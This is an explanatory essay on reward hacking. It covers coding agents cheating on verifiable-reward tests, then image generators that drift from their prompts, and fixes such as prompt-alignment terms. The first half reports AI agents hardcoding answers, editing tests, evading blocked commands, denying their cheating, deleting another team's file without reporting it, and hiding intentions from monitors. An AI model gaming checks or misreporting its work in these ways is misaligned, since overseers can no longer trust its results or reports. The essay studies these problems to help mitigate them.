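Developers can avoid a reward model's mistakes when a computer can check the answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program grades each attempt. For a coding task, it might run the model's code and give 1 point if the code passes every test and 0 if it fails any. The model is often an agent that can run commands, edit files and search the web.

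Grading a program with tests avoids the errors a learned reward model can make on unfamiliar answers. But the tests are still a proxy, because they check only a few cases and the developers want a program that works in every case.

Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The tests check four years. Program A applies the rule, while program B answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else.

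| Year | Tested? | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Both programs earn the full reward, so training strengthens whichever one the model writes. If the developers add 2028 to the listed tests, the model can add 2028 to program B. Hidden tests work better because the model can't list years it hasn't seen, but they stop working if the model finds a way to read or edit them.

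A mistake in the tests can be worse than a gap. If the developers forgot the rule about centuries and expected "yes" for 1900, program A would get no reward, and only a program that reproduced the mistake would get one. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, many RLVR tasks seem to have been malformed or impossible, and to have mainly trained models to try cheating.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks in which agents could easily write the expected answers into their code, as program B does, or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged each attempt. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. One likely reason is that a program can also fail hidden tests because of an ordinary bug, so a failure doesn't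 prove that the agent cheated.

Agents can also look up the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language model, describes agents that had to repair a bug in published software. They found the fix the software's developers had already released and based their repair on it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

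No hidden test would catch this copying, because the repair works. Someone who only wants working software might not mind it, but it is a failure when the developers want to train or measure the ability to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

When developers block one way of cheating, agents often try another. After Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to reach it with other commands. Xiaomi's team screened its training tasks for loopholes and audited the agents throughout training. It also took examples of cheating from early experiments, had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning and continue without cheating, and trained the model on the corrected versions.

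### How common it is

In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving it. When METR asked them about cheating, the models disavowed it and showed that they knew users didn't want it, so they had not misunderstood the task.

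METR also tried changing the instructions for a programming task that a model hacked 80% of the time.

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research into Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, so METR may have run each version only about 20 times, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Still, no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

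The problem continued in 2026. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a coding benchmark called MirrorCode. On METR's standard software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

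The widest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

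| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8% and overlaps with those of several other models. But that uncertainty can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. The average also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario.

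Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security and private evaluations, and its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it pays for the public tests itself and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. The ranking doesn't obviously favour customers, since a Google model came last. The company keeps the test scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

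The low rates at the top of the table are compatible with METR's high ones because Gray Swan tested newer models on what it calls ordinary tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found that some models hacked the harder versions but not the standard ones. A model that scores 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios could therefore still cheat often when it gets stuck.

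It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three benchmarks. In Cursor's results, more capable models cheat more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench shows the same pattern, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, more capable models cheat less overall.

Reward hacking can be hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human reviewers and language models can both misjudge whether an attempt was a hack. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of hacks more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write before they act, but if they include the monitor's verdict in the training reward, models can learn to hide their intentions while still cheating.

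Less is known about everyday use. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the counts don't measure how often reward hacking happens.

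### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

Cheating on coding tests produces bad code and unreliable scores, and in November 2025 Anthropic tested whether it also has wider effects. Its researchers trained a model on invented documents about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme. When the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also misbehaved more on all six of the researchers' tests of other behaviour. According to Rogero, this misbehaviour included deception, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

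The most successful remedy in the study was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model could still learn to cheat, but cheating now counted as following instructions, and learning to cheat led to much less misconduct elsewhere. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later studies found that the misconduct can remain hidden and reappear in certain contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommend the method only as one of several defences.

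One possible reason is that the lesson a model learns from an act may depend on whether the context makes the act acceptable. In an earlier experiment, in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. But Astral Codex Ten recounts that a model could write insecure code without this wider change in behavior if the user said it was for a cybersecurity class.

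Inoculation prompting can lower a model's honest performance on the task itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on a puzzle in which models could cheat, and all of them held the cheating rate below 20%. Models kept more of their honest performance than with inoculation prompting when the researchers subtracted a penalty for each hack they detected, or removed examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement learning. With one model, larger penalties also cut cheating on a separate coding benchmark from 38% to 15%. These two remedies require a way to recognise cheating during training, which is easy in a small puzzle and much harder in a large software project. The comparison also didn't measure deception or sabotage, so it doesn't show that penalties would prevent the wider misconduct that Anthropic found.

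Anthropic published a second study in August 2026, by Qi and colleagues, with a different result. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated in dozens of ways on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when somebody tried to persuade it to.

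The exception was when the researchers told the model it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. They could then get it to do things it otherwise refused to do. Faisal summarises the study more broadly, as showing that cheating leads to more serious misconduct. The summaries are compatible if the serious misconduct appeared mainly when a grader was visible.

The two Anthropic studies found different results on how far misconduct spreads beyond the tasks where a model learns to cheat. In the 2025 study, a model that learned to cheat on code also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour, while in the 2026 study the misconduct stayed within tasks that were graded or looked graded. The results may be closer than they seem, because both models behaved well in ordinary conversation, and the complex tasks on which the 2025 model still misbehaved may have resembled graded ones.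 The 2025 model had also learned about reward hacking from documents before practising it, which may have changed how it generalised.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similarly structured, so this is evidence that cheating spreads between graded tasks, but not that it spreads to ordinary conversation. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which the researchers trained on examples of cheating, carried the cheating over to new coding problems much more readily. The effect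 seems to depend on the model as well as the training.

### Whether models seek reward

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a policy but isn't necessarily what the policy seeks. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, but that doesn't mean the trained policy wants reward or even has a concept of it.

The bin-tipping vacuum cleaner may have learned only a habit of tipping its bin and sucking the dust up again. If its owner moved the dust counter to the dustpan, a robot with this habit would keep tipping its bin, while a robot that sought reward would go and find the dustpan. One way to test Turner's argument is therefore to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

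Many habits of chat models look like the first robot's. ChatGPT's goblins appeared in conversations where nobody was rewarding them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a chatbot that keeps writing like a clickbait headline after the user has complained many times. It also describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who calls such habits "reflexes" and distinguishes them from planned cheating, which takes many steps. He expects the reflexes, but not the planned cheating, to carry over from training to ordinary use.

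Planned cheating fits Turner's argument less well. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier systems mostly found exploits by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how a task is graded and then choose to cheat. In Thaman's benchmark, models wrote an explicit rationale for 72% of the hacks. But many of these rationales presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem, so not all of them are evidence that the model was aiming for a high score.

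OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this more directly. According to Rogero, they gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training progressed. Hacker Opus similarly changed its behaviour when it could see a grader.

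In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was trying only to raise its own score.

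These results are good evidence that some models now aim to satisfy graders. They don't refute Turner's claim that reward need not become a policy's goal, because reward could have shaped the goal of satisfying graders. Models still cheat after training, when passing a test earns them no reward. They may have learned to value passing for its own sake, or they may act as if they were still in training, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations. The results do count against a more reassuring version of the argument, in which trained models would rarely care about their scores.

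According to Astral Codex Ten, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that the type of grader also matters. He distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders with looser criteria, which it can only flatter or persuade, and he thinks models correctly treat people as the second type. If so, models may keep flattering the people they talk to even if they hack only automatic tests. Programmers also use automatic tests to check ordinary software, so a coding agent at work may see the tests in every project as a grader.

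## Image generators that forgot the prompt

An aesthetic predictor's score doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas the tests that grade a coding agent, though incomplete, do depend on the task. Researchers have trained image generators on the predictor's score alone. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), a method that can train an image generator on any score a computer can calculate. Later studies of reward hacking in image generators often use DDPO as a baseline.

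### Removing noise as a series of actions

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To train one, developers add noise to captioned pictures and teach a neural network to reverse the process. At every step, the network receives the noisy picture, the prompt and the step number, and predicts a slightly cleaner picture. The program then adds a little fresh noise to the prediction, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

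This training teaches the model to imitate its data, which may not be what users want. For instance, captions rarely mention a picture's file size, so users can't get a small file by asking for one in the prompt.

Black and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 steps per picture and treated each step as an action by a policy. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets its score.

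Many sequences of noisy pictures can end in the same finished picture, so nobody can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce it. Working step by step avoids this problem because the next picture at each step follows a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so its probability has an exact formula. An older approach, *reward-weighted regression*, treats the whole picture as one action and trains the model to imitate its own high-scoring pictures, which requires an approximation. DDPO scored higher on all three rewards in the comparison.

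DDPO changes the network in the direction given by this formula, called a *policy gradient*:

∇J = average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

J is the expected reward, *c* is the prompt, *x*ₜ is the picture with *t* steps left, and *x*₀ is the finished picture. The term ∇ log p is the change to the network that would make the step just taken more likely. The formula adds up these changes over all the steps, multiplies the total by the picture's reward, and averages over many pictures. Steps that led to high-scoring pictures therefore become more likely.

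Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one point in the picture at one step, and the random noise makes it 0.53. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.10, the change that favours this step is (0.53 − 0.50) / 0.10², or 3. A reward of +1.5 pushes the prediction up with a strength of 4.5, so that point will tend to be brighter next time. A reward of −1 pushes it down with a strength of 3. All 50 steps get the same reward, including any that made the picture worse, but these errors tend to cancel out over many pictures.

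DDPO normalizes each score by subtracting the average score for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If three pictures for the prompt "wolf" score 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, training makes the 6.2 picture more likely and the 5.8 picture less likely. When the scores come from an aesthetic predictor, this happens even if the 6.2 picture has no wolf in it.

### A score that never sees the prompt

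The aesthetic predictor in these experiments comes from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets, and is built on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so that a picture's embedding points in a similar direction to its own caption's embedding and in a different direction from those of other captions. The cosine of the angle between a picture's embedding and a text's embedding therefore measures how well the picture and text match. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

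The LAION predictor uses only the picture's embedding, not the prompt's. It is a *linear model*, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LAION set the weights using 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10.

A toy example with three-number embeddings shows how the two scores differ. The numbers measure how much a picture looks like a bicycle, a sunset and a painting, in that order. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a simple meaning.) The text "a bicycle" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and the aesthetic score is 5 plus the second number plus twice the third.

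| Picture | Embedding | CLIP similarity to "a bicycle" | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bicycle | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 5.6 |
| Painting of a bicycle | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Painting of a sunset | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 7.2 |

If the prompt changes to "a sunset", the similarities become 0, 0 and 0.6, while the aesthetic scores stay the same. The painting of a sunset has the highest aesthetic score of the three whatever the prompt is.

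A linear score also has a single best direction, which is the direction of its weights. In this example, an embedding of length 1 that points that way scores 7.24, the highest score possible at that length. A generator trained hard enough on the score would therefore move towards pictures whose embeddings point that way, whether the user asked for a bicycle, a wolf or a sunset.

### From drawings to one picture for everything

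Black and colleagues first tried rewards based on file size. They fixed the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, so the JPEG's size depended only on how well the picture compressed. The prompts were the names of 398 animals. When they rewarded small files, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When they rewarded large files, it added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses badly. With further training the animals disappeared, and only noise remained.

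The training prompts for the aesthetic score were 45 common animals. Naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's training data, where the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 pictures. The higher scores carried over to animals not in the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects such as toasters.

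Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each model and took these drawings from the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate, so the drawings don't show what unlimited training produces. The researchers left over-optimisation for future work.

The DDPO run in *PRDP*, which ended in similar images for every prompt, went further. It lasted 250 rounds with 512 scored pictures in each, or 128,000 in total, more than six times the number behind the wolf result. The base model was again Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the prompts were the same 45 animal names. (The paper's own training method kept the animals when its KL penalty was strong enough.)

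*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows an intermediate stage. It compared several training methods when each one's pictures scored about 7. The pictures from DDPO had become noticeably alike in style, background and sunlight. So had those from AlignProp, a method that calculates how to change a picture to raise its score and adjusts the generator accordingly. Updating DDPO's network 100 times per round instead of twice raised the score faster but made the over-optimisation worse.

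The three experiments used different settings, so their scores don't mark fixed stages, but the order is plausible. The original model nearly always draws a wolf for the prompt "wolf", so at first training can only compare wolves with other wolves, which differ mostly in style and background. Training can't favour pictures without a wolf until the model produces some.

Irrelevant pictures can also come from failed training rather than reward hacking. *PRDP* also describes DDPO training on more than 100,000 prompts, with a preference model called HPSv2 as the reward. This run produced irrelevant pictures and even meaningless noise, but its HPSv2 scores ended below those of the untrained model on every set of prompts. Reward hacking would have raised those scores, so this was a failure of training. The likely cause is that DDPO needs a reliable average score for each prompt, and this run used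 each prompt only about five times.

### Losing the subject and losing the variety

A generator that draws the same picture for every prompt has stopped following the prompt and has also lost variety, but either failure can happen alone. If it drew one particular wolf every time for "wolf" and one particular duck for "duck", it would follow the prompt without any variety. A generator that ignored the prompt could still produce a different beautiful landscape each time. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the loss of recognisable content *semantic collapse* and the loss of variety *diversity collapse*.

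The training score rises while either loss happens, so it can't be used to detect them. Researchers instead check scores that weren't used in training. Zhang and colleagues plot one such score against the training score. If the other score falls or barely rises while the training score climbs, the generator is probably over-optimising.

To check whether pictures match the prompt, researchers often use preference models such as ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, which take both the prompt and the picture as input. These models were trained on people's overall choices, so their scores depend on looks as well as on the prompt, and a lower score can mean that the pictures became uglier. CLIP similarity measures more directly whether the picture shows the requested subject. However, the LAION predictor also uses CLIP embeddings, so a picture that gets a misleading score from one may also get a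 misleading score from the other.

The same kind of check works in reverse. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and checked it with the aesthetic predictor, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" dropped within 25,000 scored pictures. The drop showed that the pictures were getting worse in some way other than the number of wolves, which the aesthetic predictor can't measure.

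LPIPS, a common measure of variety, uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look. A higher average over many pairs means more variety. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate one average over all the pictures and another over pictures made from the same prompt. Kang and colleagues use both LPIPS and DreamSim, which also compares pairs of pictures by their features.

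Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 simple animal prompts. The table shows their average results over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets, for the original model and three existing training methods. TDPO, from Zhang and colleagues, estimates a separate reward for every step. DRaFT, like AlignProp, adjusts the generator using the predictor's calculations.

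| Training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DDPO | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| TDPO | 6.78 (0.28) | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.39 (0.10) |
| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.04) |

DDPO clearly made the images less varied. The average LPIPS distance between pairs of images fell by about a quarter, far more than it varied between runs. Most of this drop must come from pictures of different animals becoming more alike. With 40 prompts, only about one pair in 40 shares a prompt, so a generator that drew one fixed picture per animal would hardly lower the average.

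It is less certain that DDPO loses content, because its ImageReward score varied widely between runs. If two runs had kept their original score of about 0.9 and one had fallen to −1, the average would be nearly the same as the reported one and the spread would be similar. DDPO may keep the subject in some runs and lose it in others. The figures for DDPO and DRaFT also come from the last version saved before over-optimisation, so they understate how bad the pictures can get.

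Kang and colleagues measured a larger loss in a test that limited how many pictures the aesthetic predictor could score. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached an aesthetic score of 6.63, but its ImageReward was −1.35 (standard deviation 1.30). Its LPIPS was 0.47, close to DDPO's 0.48 in the table. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that generators with similar variety can differ greatly in how well they follow the prompt.

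Both 2025 papers present new methods that outperform these baselines, so the researchers had less reason to tune the baselines carefully. The papers also share several authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But *PRDP* and Zhang and colleagues also report the general pattern.

### A flaw in the predictor or a missing instruction

An image generator can learn to disregard its prompt even when the predictor that scores its images is accurate. If the prompt was "wolf" and the predictor gives a beautiful sunset 7 out of 10, that may be an accurate score for the sunset's looks. *PRDP* nevertheless gives forgotten prompts as its example of reward hacking in image generators, which it describes as exploiting inaccuracies in the reward model.

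The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows where the prompt comes in. When the reward depends only on the picture *x*, the formula is:

π\*(x | c) = π₀(x | c) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z(c)

The prompt *c* appears in the reference model's probability, π₀, and in the rescaling factor Z, but not in the reward. Z is the same for every picture made from that prompt, so only the model's earlier training can make a wolf more likely than a sunset when the prompt is "wolf".

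Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to generate a particular image of a wolf as a particular image of a sunset, but the sunset scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the sunset's relative probability by e², or about 7, so the wolf is still 135 times as likely. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁸, or about 3,000, and the sunset becomes three times as likely as the wolf. The multiplier is the same for every prompt, so a weak enough penalty makes the sunset more likely than the wolf wherever the reference model gives the sunset any chance.

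Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty for moving away from the original model. DDPO limits how far the network can change in response to each batch of pictures, but these small changes can add up over a long run. The pictures then match the prompt only as long as the network retains the original model's behavior.

The file-size experiment is the clearest evidence that leaving something out of a reward is enough to cause reward hacking. A computer measures file size exactly, so the generator had no learned error to exploit, yet it still ended up drawing noise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes missing from a proxy applies here, because a recognisable animal needs smooth areas, which make the file smaller and lower the reward.

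How good a picture looks conflicts less directly with what it shows, since a picture of a wolf can be beautiful. Lee and colleagues' own method raised the aesthetic score to 8.04 while ImageReward stayed at 0.95, about where it started. A generator trained on a reward that leaves out the prompt therefore won't necessarily drift away from it. But the reward doesn't penalize drifting, so the generator will drift if pictures of something else score higher.

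The predictor's errors probably influence where the generator drifts. LAION's weights come from ratings of existing images, and they may not be accurate for pictures that score higher than almost any of those. Even the shift to drawings partly reflects the predictor's training data. People may really have preferred the artwork in LAION's data, but that doesn't mean every user who types "wolf" would rather have a drawing than a photograph.

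Showing people the collapsed pictures without the prompts could separate the two causes. If people rated the pictures as highly as the predictor did, the only fault would be that the reward ignored the prompt. If they found the pictures dull or ugly, the generator would also have exploited the predictor's errors. Better ratings could correct those errors, but even a predictor that scored beauty perfectly would still give the sunset a top score when the user had asked for a wolf.

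## Adding a prompt-alignment term to the reward

Developers who want the generator to keep drawing wolves usually add a second score to the reward, one that depends on the prompt. This *prompt-alignment term* measures how faithfully a picture shows what its prompt asks for. (It has nothing to do with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.)

An early example is Promptist, a small language model that Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*. Promptist rewrites the user's prompt before Stable Diffusion receives it, mostly by adding words about style, and leaves the image generator unchanged. For example, it keeps "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" and adds "digital Art" and the name of a popular fantasy artist.

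Hao and colleagues first trained the language model to imitate prompts that people had polished by hand, then used reinforcement learning. The policy is the rewriting model, and its reward depends on three pictures that Stable Diffusion makes from the new prompt. If the reward measured only looks, the model could replace the rabbit with a mountain sunset. Promptist therefore uses this reward:

reward = aesthetic gain + min(20c − 5.6, 0) − KL penalty

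The aesthetic gain is the aesthetic score of pictures made from the new prompt, minus the score of pictures made from the user's original prompt. The term *c* is the CLIP similarity between a new picture and the user's original prompt. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the way it wrote prompts before reinforcement learning.

### A penalty below 0.28 and nothing above it

The alignment term is the lower of 20*c* − 5.6 and 0, where *c* is the similarity between the image and the prompt. Below a similarity of 0.28, each 0.01 drop in *c* lowers the term by 0.2. Above 0.28, the term stays at zero, so a closer match adds no reward.

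Hao and colleagues chose these numbers to suit the usual range of CLIP scores for real pictures, which is much lower than in the earlier toy example. They consider a picture above 0.28 reasonably relevant, and beyond that point they want the model to improve the picture's appearance. Keeping the term flat above 0.28 also removes any incentive to keep raising the CLIP score, which could lead the model to exploit CLIP's mistakes.

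The prompt-alignment term has to compare the picture with the original prompt. If it used the rewritten prompt, the model could change "a rabbit" to "a mountain sunset", get a picture of a mountain sunset, and receive no penalty.

The cap applies to each picture separately, so a very good match can't make up for a bad one. Pictures made from unchanged user prompts had an average similarity of 0.28, yet their average reward was about −0.3. An unchanged prompt has no aesthetic gain, so the negative average must come from pictures whose similarity was below 0.28.

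### Choosing between three pictures

Suppose a generator makes three pictures for the same prompt. Picture A is plain but faithful to the prompt, B is beautiful but mostly shows something else, and C is attractive and nearly as faithful as A. The table uses the aesthetic score instead of the gain, which doesn't affect the ranking because all three pictures have the same baseline.

| Picture | Aesthetic score | c | Alignment term | Total | Total with a quarter of the term |
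|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6.8 | 0.20 | −1.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| C | 6.2 | 0.27 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 6.15 |

B wins on aesthetics alone. With the full prompt-alignment term, C wins and B comes last. If the developers multiply the term by a quarter, B wins again because its penalty is only 0.4 points. B beats C at any multiplier below about 0.43. Above 3.5, the plain picture A wins, because the penalty for C's small shortfall then outweighs its better looks.

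The term also changes the result of the earlier example, where a sunset scored 2 points more than a wolf and overtook it for the prompt "wolf" at β = 0.25. Suppose the sunset's similarity to the prompt is 0.15 and the wolf's is 0.28. The term lowers the sunset's score by 2.6 points relative to the wolf's, so the sunset now scores 0.6 less. Training then makes the wolf about 11,000 times as likely as the sunset, up from 1,000 times before training. For the prompt "sunset", the term would penalise the wolf instead.

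A high enough aesthetic score can still outweigh the penalty. For example, a sunset would earn a higher reward than the wolf if its aesthetic score were more than 2.6 points higher.

### What Promptist achieved

The table shows average scores for pictures made from real users' prompts.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Polished by a person | 5.87 | 0.26 |
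| Rewritten after imitation training only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Promptist made images look much better but match the prompt slightly less closely. Their average similarity to the prompt was 0.26, which lowers the reward by at least 0.4 points, but their aesthetic score rose by 0.79. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough, and human-polished prompts had the same average.

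Reinforcement learning raised both scores compared with imitation alone, which suggests that the alignment term helped. But similarity rose by only 0.01, and the experiments don't include a version trained without the term. Human judges generally preferred Promptist's pictures to those from the original prompts. Hao and colleagues report this as a judgement of which pictures were more pleasing, so it doesn't show whether people thought the pictures still showed the subject of the original prompt.

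A fixed threshold penalizes prompts whose pictures rarely reach 0.28. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a relative threshold in *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* to choose training examples for a similar rewriting model. They kept a longer prompt only if its picture looked better than the short prompt's picture and matched the short prompt at least as well, within a set tolerance. They also let the model apply an added word during only part of denoising, and found that artist names and texture words worked better in the second half.

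### What different scorers can detect

CLIP is only one possible *alignment scorer*, the model that computes the prompt-alignment term. If the prompt is "two red apples on a blue plate" and the picture shows three green apples beside a blue plate, the number, colour and position are all wrong, but different scorers would detect different mistakes.

CLIP might give this picture a high score just because it contains apples and a plate, since a single similarity score can be high even when the number or position of objects is wrong. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers with people's choices between pictures. CLIP's scores matched those choices 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's choices also depend on looks, so this tests CLIP more as a complete reward than as an alignment scorer.

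Preference models such as ImageReward, HPS and PickScore judge looks and prompt match together, so a beautiful picture of three green apples could beat a dull picture of two red ones. Experts compared 137,000 pairs of pictures to provide ImageReward's training data, using prompts from real users. In Ba and colleagues' test, HPS agreed with people 72.9% of the time. (A newer scorer called ICT reached 87.6%, but some of the same researchers had built both ICT and part of the test data.)

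Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, made over a million prompts from pairs of objects, such as "an apple next to an avocado". They scored each picture with an object detector, which finds and names the objects in a picture. The reward was the detector's average confidence that each object in the prompt was present. Training with this reward raised the average from 0.094 to 0.221 for objects used in training, and from 0.102 to 0.231 for objects left out of training.

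This reward ignores the words between the object names in the prompt. An apple far from the avocado gets the same reward as one next to it, and the picture of three green apples would get the full reward for containing apples and a plate. The average can also hide a missing object, because confidences of 0.9 and 0 give the same reward as 0.45 and 0.45.

When a prompt asks for written words, developers can score the picture using a program that reads text in images. One such reward starts at 1 and subtracts the number of letters that need changing, divided by the length of the requested text. If a sign should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN", the score is 0.75. The program reads the sign accurately, but the score doesn't measure anything else in the picture.

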